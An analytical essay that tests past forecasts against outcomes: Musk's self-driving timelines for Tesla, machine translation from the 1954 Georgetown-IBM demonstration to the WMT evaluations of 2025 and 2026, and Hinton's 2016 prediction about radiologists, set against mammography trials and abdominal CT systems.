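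In his latest forecast, at Tesla's shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk said he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). If he is wrong, his Brier score will be 0.98, almost the worst possible. He also called himself certain in February 2019, so his stated confidence has been no better a guide than his dates.

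It may be hard to agree on whether Musk was wrong to forecast that Teslas would be able to drive themselves worldwide in 2027. According to trend's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026), he added that actual availability would depend on regulators. Software can "work" in a country where nobody may use it, and outsiders would have no way to check that, though they could more easily verify the date it was deployed.

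### What Tesla offers in December 2026

Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. It began removing these monitors in January 2026. Cars with no employee on board now carry passengers in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. The service areas range from 690 square miles in Austin to 24 in Tampa. In October, before Fort Worth and San Antonio opened, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) found that the cars kept to low-speed routes and largely avoided highways.

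By December 4, Texas had registered 1,958 Tesla vehicles for driverless service. Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals, made up 1,224 of them, and the rest were Model Ys. Registration only means that a car is allowed to operate. By late November, riders had logged 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs then registered, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). Some of the others may have been operating without being logged, but the active fleet is probably smaller than the number registered.

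The service is growing fast from a small base. In July, Musk said that mileage was rising by more than 10% a week. His claim held up, as Tesla's total without a monitor then rose from 380,000 miles to nearly 2 million by October, or about 13% a week. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, puts Tesla's best week at 558,000 driverless miles, compared with a weekly average of 3.9 million for Waymo in the spring. On December 2, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, says it was unclear whether this included miles with a person supervising.

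Tesla's driverless taxi service is still far from reaching half the US population, as Musk forecast in July 2025 that it would. Roughly a tenth of Americans live in the metropolitan areas where it operates, and it covers only part of each. By October 2025, Musk had cut the target to eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of that year, according to VectorShift's summary of an earnings call. He made that forecast ten weeks before the deadline, when he could presumably see which cities were nearly ready, but Tesla ended the year with two. It reached eight in November 2026, if the San Francisco Bay Area is included, where the cars have drivers.

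There is still little data on the safety of Tesla's robotaxis. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, most of them driven with a monitor aboard. The robotaxis therefore crashed once every 57,000 miles, whereas the average American driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles, according to Tesla. The company later reported "zero notable incidents" in its first 380,000 miles without a monitor (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" covered every minor collision, an average driver would have about a one-in-five chance of driving that far without one.

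The software Tesla owners can buy, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a level 2 system, so they must supervise it. In October Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. He described owners adding their cars to Tesla's taxi fleet, so a car would drive itself only where the taxis already run. This is a much smaller promise than a car that takes a sleeping owner anywhere. Model Ys would come first. Mehrotra (2026), in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*, points out that Tesla had not explained how earnings or insurance would work.

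Some owners may not get even that. In 2016 Tesla said all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that on the October 2026 earnings call, Tesla skipped a popular shareholder question about upgrading cars with an older computer, HW3.

Tesla also plans to sell "a few" Cybercabs to customers this month. In *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, Dow (2026) doubts that a buyer could use one before the unsupervised software arrives. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), Tesla's staff move stuck cars remotely, and the software that would let an owner do so is unfinished.

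### Why Musk may be an unusual forecaster

Tesla sells the self-driving software that Musk makes forecasts about. In the second quarter of 2026, 55% of its North American deliveries came with FSD, and 1.5 million people worldwide were paying for it, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Many of them no doubt value the supervised version as it is, but a buyer who expects the car to drive itself next year has a reason to pay more today.

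The share price depends on the forecast too. Tesla was worth $1.68 trillion in early December, or about 196 times the earnings that analysts expect for 2027. When Musk and his executives spoke more cautiously about robotaxis in July, the shares fell 9.8%, a loss of more than $140 billion in value, according to Reuters' *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). That caution can't explain the whole fall, since Tesla's profit margin on cars had also dropped. Still, Musk has good reason to expect that forecasting a later date would lower the share price.

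Missing an early date has harmed Musk less. In September 2024 a judge dismissed a lawsuit by investors who said that his statements about autonomy had misled them. Tesla's lawyers had successfully argued that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism. It seems odd to treat them as an expert's best estimate when Tesla's own defence was that they were vague.

Musk may have believed his forecasts even though he had incentives to make them, and he has called himself pathologically optimistic. But evidence against his July 2025 forecast was available that month, when Fortune (2025) described a tracker run by Tesla owners. It recorded a critical disengagement (the driver taking over to avoid danger) about every 340 miles. Even if only one in ten of those would have ended in a collision, the software would have crashed about 67 times as often per mile as the average driver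 does by Tesla's figures. Musk expected to close that gap within five months for owners in some places.

His goal is also harder than Waymo's. He wants a car that works on any road using only cameras, whereas Waymo adds laser sensors and opens one mapped area at a time. A taxi company can keep its cars off difficult roads, stop service in a storm and send someone to rescue a stuck vehicle, but an owner on a mountain road at night has no such support. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* quotes a reader who makes much the same point and thinks Tesla's months of labelling features of Austin's streets were a substitute for mapping the city.

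Elluswamy says Tesla has shown that cameras are enough. Its driverless taxis show that cameras can be enough for a limited service, but they are much weaker evidence that cameras are enough on every road in every kind of weather. The delay therefore reflects the difficulty of level 5 as well as Musk's optimism, and we can't tell from the record how much each contributed.

Regulation explains less of the delay than Musk's caveats suggest. Texas and Florida allow driverless cars, yet Tesla expanded slowly there. Musk gave a different reason on the July earnings call, saying that injuring even one person would make headlines worldwide and prompt regulators to act against the company, according to AllMind's transcript. Lambert attributes Tesla's continued use of drivers in California to its reluctance to share the data the state requires for more advanced systems.

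### Late but delivered

Reuters' *Elon Musk’s late and unfulfilled Tesla promises* (2025) quotes Musk as saying in his defence that he delivers in the end, "which is the important thing". Some of his promises have now come true, so this claim can be tested.

| Promise | Due | What happened | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production of the Cybercab (October 2024) | 2026 | Began in April 2026, very slowly | 0.7 |
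| Production of the Cybertruck pickup (November 2019) | Late 2021 | Began in 2023 | About 1.8 |
| Production of the Semi truck (November 2017) | 2019 | Began in October 2022, then stalled | 2.3 |
| Unsupervised paid rides in Austin (January 2025) | June 2025 | First cars without a monitor in January 2026 | 2.3 |
| New Roadster sports car (November 2017) | 2020 | Not in production; now planned for 2028 | At least 2.9 |
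| Any driverless Tesla taxis (April 2019) | 2020 | January 2026 | 4.0 |

The defence has some merit. Sceptics who said Tesla would never run a taxi with nobody on board were wrong, and the company did it with cameras. Its delays in building new vehicles are also close to the factors of 1.6 to 2.2 at Google and General Motors. But the table includes only the weakest form of the 2019 taxi promise. Musk promised over a million taxis, and six years after the deadline the Texas register lists about 0.2% of that number.

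Tesla has also delivered driving software on time, but with a person in the driver's seat. In October 2014 Musk promised automated highway driving for the following year, and it arrived in October 2015. In August 2022 he promised a wide release of FSD by the end of the year, and it came in November. Both were level 2 systems. Removing the person has taken much longer than he said it would.

The defence sets no date for "in the end", so no delay can count against it. It gives a reason to think that owners may one day sleep in their Teslas, but almost no help in predicting when. Applying the taxi promise's factor of 4 to the latest forecast would give early 2031. That date deserves little weight because the factor depends heavily on which year's promise one starts from. For the 2014 forecast, arrival in early 2031 would mean a factor of only 1.8.

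## Machine translation from 1954 to 2026

Translation has a much longer record than driving. Léon Dostert, a linguist at Georgetown University, made the first widely publicised forecast of machine translation in January 1954, giving it five years at most. Machines now match professional translators on many texts. Dostert was late by anywhere from about four years to more than six decades, depending on how one interprets his forecast.

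### Six rules and 250 words

On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed English translations almost at once. Newspapers reported a forecast by Dostert, who had brought IBM into the project, that machines might well be translating in important areas of several languages "five, perhaps three, years hence."

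*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) explains how the system worked. Its dictionary held 250 word stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents and a set of numerical codes. Six rules used the codes to choose between the equivalents and order the words. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", and its code made the program check the next item in the sentence. If that item was the ending *-a*, which carried the code 222, the program chose the second equivalent, "angle". The code 221 would have made it choose "coal". Another rule reversed pairs of words, so that *gyeneral mayor* came out as "major general".

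Checking a neighbouring item was enough because the team had built the dictionary around the sentences it planned to show. Most of the 60 or so sentences were about organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical method from potatoes". The Russian preposition *k* has many translations, but the dictionary listed only two.

The New York Herald Tribune reported an estimate that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which is 80 times the vocabulary with only about 17 times the rules. But ambiguity grows quickly with vocabulary, because a larger dictionary must list third and fourth meanings for many words. In ordinary text, the clue to the right meaning may be several sentences away or not in the text at all.

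### Bar-Hillel's box and pen

In a 1960 survey of the field, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation at MIT in the early 1950s, used this last difficulty to argue that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was a story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen."

A human reader understands that the pen in "The box was in the pen" is a playpen. Grammar can't settle this, because "pen" is a noun in both senses. Counting nearby words doesn't help much, since "The pen was in the box" contains the same words but probably refers to a writing pen. Readers know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and they infer which could contain which. Bar-Hillel concluded that a translating machine would need general knowledge of the world and the ability to reason from it. He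 considered giving the machine a universal encyclopedia but dismissed the idea as "utterly chimerical", because the facts that people know are in a sense infinite in number.

This last step turned out to be wrong. Language models pick up a great deal of knowledge about boxes and playpens by learning to predict words in enormous amounts of text, so nobody had to write the encyclopedia. Current models translate Bar-Hillel's passage correctly. That alone is weak evidence because the passage is so famous, but the models also do well on newly written texts, which contain plenty of similar ambiguities.

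The rest of Bar-Hillel's argument has held up better. He said a machine would need general knowledge to translate well, and systems without it kept making the kind of mistake he described. The best translation systems today are general-purpose language models, which have the kind of knowledge he thought nobody could give a machine.

### What ALPAC found

By 1964 the US agencies funding machine translation research wanted it assessed, so they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reported in November 1966. The committee defined machine translation as producing useful text "without recourse to human translation or editing", which amounts to full automation. By that standard, it found that nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text and saw no immediate prospect of it (summarised in Hutchins 1996, *ALPAC*).

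The committee had good evidence. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the output, which is called post-editing. The result took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. The Air Force's system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because of editing and production, while outside contractors took at least 65. The committee also found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month.

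ALPAC's cost comparison is still useful for understanding when people accept rough translations. It assumed that unedited machine output took twice as long to read as a good human translation. Let H be the cost of a human translation, M the cost of a machine translation, R the cost of one person's time reading the good version, and N the number of readers. The human translation is cheaper overall when

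H + RN < M + 2RN, or N > (H − M) ÷ R

The committee put this threshold at about 20 readers, so by its own figures raw machine output was cheaper for documents with fewer readers. The committee complained elsewhere that some translated journals had very small circulations.

Hutchins also criticises some of the committee's evidence. The committee compared the poor output of systems working on unprepared text with the polished sentences of 1954, which came from a system built to produce exactly those sentences. In a test of post-editing, eight translators found it harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, but the main report emphasised the complaints. The committee's famous figure of $20 million in government spending included computer equipment and other research, and Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer.

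The ALPAC report ended substantial US government funding for machine translation for about twenty years, and researchers became embarrassed to admit an interest in the subject. But funding was already falling. Georgetown had received none since 1963, and projects at three other universities had ended by 1964. Research continued in Europe and Japan, and in a few American universities into the 1970s. So it's hard to say how much of the later delay the report caused, especially since the methods that eventually worked needed far more computing power and digital text than anyone had in 1966.

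### Learning from translated text

Around 1990, researchers at IBM stopped writing rules and began to estimate probabilities from texts that already existed in two languages, chiefly the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. To translate a French sentence *f*, their system looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first term is the probability of the English sentence *e* on its own, which the system could learn from English text alone. The second is the probability of the French sentence given the English one, which it learned from translated pairs. A wrong word choice could score low because it rarely matched the original or because it produced unnatural English. Google launched a free translation service using this method in 2006.

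These systems worked with short phrases, so they could rarely use a clue from an earlier sentence. In 2016 Google began switching to neural networks, which read a whole sentence before translating it and choose each new word based on all the words they have already produced. Large language models extended this to whole documents and can also follow instructions about tone or terminology.

### The 2018 claim of human parity

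In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual judges compared translations with the Chinese original and scored each from 0 to 100. The researchers defined parity as scores not significantly different from those of professional translators, and their best systems met this standard. The test is slightly lenient, since a small experiment can miss a real difference. The judges also saw only one sentence at a time, which was a more serious problem.

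Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison later that year with professional translators as judges. They used Microsoft's published translations and asked the judges to choose between machine and human versions, both for single sentences and for whole documents.

| Judged on | Text shown | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
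| Accuracy | Whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency | Whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When the judges saw the whole document, they rated the human translation as more accurate. They could then notice, for instance, that the machine had translated the same name in three different ways, each plausible in its own sentence. They rated the human version as more fluent even for single sentences, which suggests that the choice of judges also affected the result. That year, Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, which made them easier to translate back. The 2018 system was impressive, but it had matched humans only on an easier version of the task.

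### The WMT evaluations of 2025 and 2026

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has since corrected most of these faults. For the 2025 evaluation, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025) collected recent texts in their original languages, picking difficult documents where they had enough to choose from. They had people judge translations for 16 language pairs. For most pairs, the judges marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100, with the rest of the document in view. Each passage was judged twice, which made it possible to check whether judges agreed.

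Human translations were available for 15 of the language pairs. They ranked first alone in five and tied for first in one (English to Korean). In the other nine, at least one machine ranked higher. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, matched or beat the human translation in ten pairs. This is much stronger evidence of parity than there was in 2018, but the details complicate it.

| Translation | Judges | Human score | Best machine score |
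|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | Professional translators | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | Professional translators | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | Professional translators or linguists | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Chinese | Professional translators or linguists | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| English to Czech | University linguists, researchers and students | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Czech to German | University linguists, researchers and students | 82.8 | 90.7 |
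| English to Russian | Paid bilingual crowd workers | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| English to Maasai | Paid bilingual crowd workers | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The results differed by type of judge. The human version took or shared first place in five of the six language pairs judged by professional translators or linguists with experience of evaluating translations, but in only one of the nine judged by university staff and students or by crowd workers. The judges may not be the whole explanation, because the languages differed too and machines are weaker in small ones such as Icelandic. Still, professionals were also harder on machines in 2018. One person judged all of the English to Czech translations, and another may have judged all of the Czech to German ones.

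On the other hand, a researcher with translation experience marked 40 of the Serbian documents again and still found Gemini clearly better than the human translator. Kocmi and colleagues caution that WMT's human translations come from professionals but aren't checked repeatedly, as a sworn legal translation or a published novel would be. So the machines had matched ordinary professional work, the standard for the capability date, but not necessarily the best that people can do.

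Human and machine translations into Maasai tied, but both scored below 10 out of 100, so matching humans doesn't always mean a system translates well. Kocmi and colleagues call translation into Maasai largely unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili instead.

For 2026, WMT moved further away from treating human translation as the standard. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten language pairs had no human translation for comparison. Kanojia and colleagues built substitute references by having seven models translate each document and using automatic scores to select one translation. In the human evaluation, the selected translations did as well as the strongest competing systems when they came from a leading model, but scored up to 17 points lower when they didn't.

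Their project also revealed a weakness in automatic scoring. Of 3,277 documents that an early version of the method selected, about 145 were in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. The scoring programs had rated these above correct translations, which is a good reason to be wary of any claim of parity that rests only on automatic scores.

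The most interesting comparison from 2026 comes from *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), which used a language model to rank the entries. Translations that people made by correcting a machine's draft had an average rank of 1.3 across six language pairs, while those people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3 across seven. This result needs some caution, because the model may simply be biased towards polished text over a first draft. If people agree with its ranking, though, the best translator at the end of 2026 is a person working with a machine, and a person working alone is well behind several machines.

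Human judges often disagree about translation quality, which makes it hard to say exactly when machines matched human translators. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), the Chinese company Tencent had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations. Their scores for a typical translation had a standard deviation of about 16 points out of 100. When choosing the better of two translations, they agreed with an expert consensus only 55% of the time on average. A difference of two or three points between a good machine and a good translator therefore means little for any single text.

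The tests also contain harder material than most people translate. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) report in *North Small Translate* that an early version of Cohere's model translated more than 90% of its training documents without a major error, according to an automatic judge. They had to search for difficult texts to improve it further.

Some systems in use are less good. Tencent tested its previous model, which is much smaller than the leading ones, on 5,000 real-world samples and found an accuracy problem in 56% of the outputs. The new version makes far fewer mistakes, but fluent translations that omit a clause are still common.

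### Free translation for everyone, checked translation for some

People were using unedited machine translation long before it was good. By 1963 Georgetown's system was running at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and at a European atomic research centre in Italy, where scientists used its output to find out what Russian papers were about. The website AltaVista offered free translation to the public from late 1997. By 2016 Google was translating more than 100 billion words a day for over 500 million people. If a professional translates 2,500 words a day, that is the daily output of 40 million translators, although almost nobody would have paid to have most of those words translated.

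ALPAC's inequality explains why quality mattered so little here. When only one person wants to glance at a web page, N = 1, and a human translation would cost many times what that person's reading time is worth. For such uses, the alternative to a bad translation is usually no translation.

People kept checking machine translations where a mistake could have serious consequences. Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* described in 2023 how a translator of legal documents in Spain handles the English word "trust". ChatGPT translated it as *confianza*, which means confidence in someone. The legal concept has 20 or 30 possible translations, and choosing one requires knowledge of both legal systems and of the document's purpose. Current models have far more legal knowledge than the ChatGPT of 2023, but some courts and government agencies require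 an expert to sign off on a translation however good the model is.

In 2019 Elaine Khoong and colleagues tested Google Translate on an emergency department's discharge instructions. It translated 92% of sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese, but 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones contained errors that could have caused significant harm. In 2024 US health regulators began requiring a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical texts.

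Publishing is a less clear case. Literary texts got the highest scores in WMT's 2025 evaluation, ahead of news and social media. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that scoring by marking errors may reward a translation that has no mistakes but has lost the author's voice. The Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning announced a trial of machine translation in 2024, but limited it to fewer than ten commercial novels and kept an editor involved. Amazon has been less cautious, and in November 2025 it began offering automatic translation to self-published authors.

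### What happened to translators

The best evidence on jobs comes from *Lost in translation*, by the Oxford economists Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025). They compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate became available as a phone app. They used online interest in the app to measure its use in each area, and found that translator employment did worse where use was higher. Demand for foreign-language skills in other jobs also fell for every language examined, including Spanish, Chinese and German.

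Cities where many people search for Google Translate may differ from others in immigration or trade, which could make a simple comparison misleading. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much an area uses the app but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. They added placebo tests, which repeat the analysis where there should be no effect, and report that both methods supported the result. However, translators often work remotely for clients elsewhere, so app use in their own city may be a poor measure of demand for their work.

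In an essay for Convoco, economists estimate that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Employment still rose. Understanding AI gives official figures of 58,400 translators and interpreters in 2010 and 69,400 in 2021, an increase of 19%. The missing jobs equal about 40% of the 2021 workforce. Manning (2026), in *Translation in the Age of AI*, reports that Frey, one of the economists, does not regard this as "mass displacement".

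Pay fell before employment did. The median income of American translators and interpreters fell 8% between 2010 and 2021, from $60,357 to $55,483 in 2023 dollars. FT中文网's *How AI has de-skilled translation* finds that their pay relative to the average American worker peaked around 2010, about when growth in their numbers nearly stopped. It describes the arrival of large language models as a second turning point.

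Post-editing explains part of the decline in pay. In 2023 an edited machine translation cost customers about 60% as much as a conventional one. If the translator's rate per word falls in the same proportion, she has to work about 1.7 times as fast to earn the same income. Some manage this easily, but many told Understanding AI that correcting a poor draft took longer than translating from scratch. Customers also ordered more translation because it was cheaper, which helped keep translators employed.

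The newest surveys have gloomier results. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, invited the 2,750 members of Quebec's professional association to take part at the end of 2025. Many reported losing work, and most of those who answered said their work was shifting towards post-editing. Of 197 who were asked whether AI had made them think of leaving the profession, 29% said yes and 18% were undecided. Only 175 people finished the survey, and worried translators may have been more likely to answer, so these percentages may not apply to the whole profession. Stronger evidence comes from the Canadian government's Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, which plans to cut a quarter of its staff by 2030.

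Bowker and Rodrigues also found a possible problem for the supply of new translators. Almost half of the 48 respondents who could supervise students on work placements had become less willing or were no longer willing to do so. Beginners used to learn on simple texts, which machines now translate.

### Dating the three events

The capability date for translating ordinary documents between major languages is about 2025, close to the median forecast of 2024 that AI researchers gave in a 2016 survey. The date is arguably 2024, since WMT's human translations fell outside the top group in four of 11 language pairs that year. Machine translation for Maasai had not reached this capability by 2025.

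Machine translation was in use decades before it could match professional translators. Scientists had unedited translations in the early 1960s and the public had them in 1997, because readers who only want the gist don't need professional quality. Machine translation has mostly not been used without a human check for contracts or patients' instructions, where every sentence has to be right.

Dostert's stretch factor depends on which of these he meant. The table uses his longer wait of five years.

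| What counts as success | Year | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories use unedited translations from Russian | 1963 | 1.8 |
| The public can get rough translations between several languages | 1997 | 8.8 |
| Machines match professionals on documents in several languages | 2025 | About 14 |

The 1963 date is too generous, because he forecast success in several languages. But he limited his forecast to "important functional areas", so it would be harsh to require parity with professionals on every kind of document. The 1997 date seems the fairest of the three, and by that measure his forecast still came true almost 39 years late.

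The date when machines began to displace translators is the least certain. Employment of translators in the United States grew more slowly from about 2010 but was still higher in 2021 than in 2010. The cuts in Canada and the reports of lost work suggest that a fall may have begun in the mid-2020s. If so, translators' jobs started to disappear at about the time machines matched human translators, more than 60 years after people first read unchecked machine translations.

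## Radiology

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, seemed exposed to automation because they work with digital images, and recognising images was one of the first things that modern neural networks did really well. Rough machine translations found users early because many readers wanted only the gist of a text, but cancer scans need to be read accurately, so radiologists might otherwise have expected to be safer than translators.

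In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that neither of the AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected, and that Gans himself found the argument compelling.

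Hinton predicted that AI would read images better than radiologists, which concerns the capability date, and that radiologists would lose their work, which concerns the displacement date. He also advised people to stop training radiologists. Gans thinks only the claim about reading images was within Hinton's expertise. The five-year deadline passed in November 2021 and the ten-year deadline in November 2026.

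### Whether AI reads images better

The best evidence comes from breast screening. In the Swedish trial MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. In the other, software first scored each mammogram, then sent it to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) presents them alongside the earlier ones.

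| Outcome | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The fall in cancers between screenings could be due to chance, because the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed only to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it did. It didn't measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

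A radiologist still looked at every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial compared radiologists with AI to radiologists without it. A Spanish trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues came closer to testing Hinton's claim, which was about AI on its own. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the software labelled low-risk mammograms normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the others with its help. The researchers applied this method and ordinary double reading to the same 31,301 women. *When the Robot Says "You're Fine" and Is Actually Right* (2026) reports that the AI method found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for double reading, and cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. The comparison leaves out cancers that both methods missed, at least until they cause symptoms.

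Studies have also compared software with radiologists. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a comparison published in 2019 in which one system beat 61% of 101 radiologists without seeing the women's earlier mammograms. It also cites a review of 16 studies that measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen scan with the disease than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In experiments with standard digital mammograms, AI had an AUC of 0.87 and radiologists 0.81. But AI was only about as good as the radiologists who had originally read the scans in real screening programmes. Radiologists may try harder, or have more information, when a patient is waiting for the result.

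Until recently, success on mammograms implied little about the rest of radiology, because each system looked for only one disease or a few. In September 2026, researchers from Alibaba and a hospital in Hangzhou published a broader system, DAMO RADAR, which looks for 146 conditions on abdominal CT scans. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) explains that earlier attempts matched a whole scan to a whole written report, and small abnormalities got lost. RADAR instead divides the abdomen into organs, as radiologists do when reading a scan, and learns to match each organ to the sentences about it in the report.

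RADAR's average AUC was 0.913 at its home hospital. In a reading test against 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals, it was more accurate on average than 23 of them, and the three who beat it were all senior. Its AUC was 0.904 for 17 common conditions on 27,267 emergency scans, even though its developers hadn't trained it specifically for emergencies.

General-purpose models have improved even faster, from a much lower level. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested radiologists, trainees and five chatbots on 50 deliberately difficult images, asking for a single diagnosis for each. Radiologists got 83% right on average, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Within three months, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 57%, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

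In 2026 the same laboratory tested 16 models on 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the most accurate model, again Gemini 3 Pro, was nearly as accurate as the radiologists. But the laboratory's main score also depended on confidence. A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident mistake lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Developers have since released newer models, so the gap may already be smaller. The gap matters because a hospital can send a doctor the cases that a model is unsure about but has no simple way to find the confident mistakes.

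### How well the systems travel

A system can do worse at hospitals other than the one that supplied its training scans, because the scanners, patients and practices differ. RADAR's average AUC fell only from 0.913 to about 0.895 at eight outside hospitals. Each of those hospitals had cases of only 68 to 136 of the conditions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a large drop would probably have shown up.

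Other medical software has performed poorly in wider use. In the 1990s American hospitals widely adopted programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. In *Premature Autopsy*, Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, writes that their accuracy plummeted in community practice. He blames the way doctors responded to the marks as much as the programs themselves. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system, already in hospital use, that had an AUC of just 0.63 when outsiders checked it. Detecting sepsis doesn't involve reading images, but the case illustrates how long a deployed system can perform poorly before anyone measures it.

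On this evidence, software probably matched competent radiologists on screening mammograms by about 2019, ahead of Hinton's five-year deadline. For abdominal CT scans, the capability date is about September 2026, which gives a stretch factor of 2 if he meant five years and just under 1 if he meant ten. AI still doesn't do better than radiologists on everything they read, so for that broader claim the factor is at least 2 on the five-year deadline and at least 1 on the ten-year deadline. Hinton was therefore much closer on capability than his reputation suggests, but only for part of the work or on the ten-year deadline.

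### What software may read alone

By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, according to Knowable Magazine, and about three-quarters were for radiology. The count is a poor measure of how much reading these devices do. Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa, who points out that most of them look for a single finding in a single type of image. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

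Almost all of these devices also assist a doctor who still reads the scan. Medicare and Medicaid, the American government's main health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. The share of American scans read by software alone must therefore be close to zero.

European regulators have gone further. On September 2, 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced a certificate for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. Every other mammogram still goes to at least one radiologist, and the certificate applies only to organised screening, not to women with symptoms. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), the certificate covers 32 countries. The Lithuanian company Oxipit had already obtained a European certificate in 2022 for similar software that reports healthy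 chest X-rays. Outside radiology, the FDA authorised a system in 2018 that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs without a doctor interpreting them.

About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so Vara's software could in principle do much of the reading. Vara monitors each clinic because the software's accuracy can drift with new hardware, new ways of working or a different mix of patients. If the cancer detection rate or another measure moves outside set limits, the system switches the clinic back to having radiologists read every mammogram.

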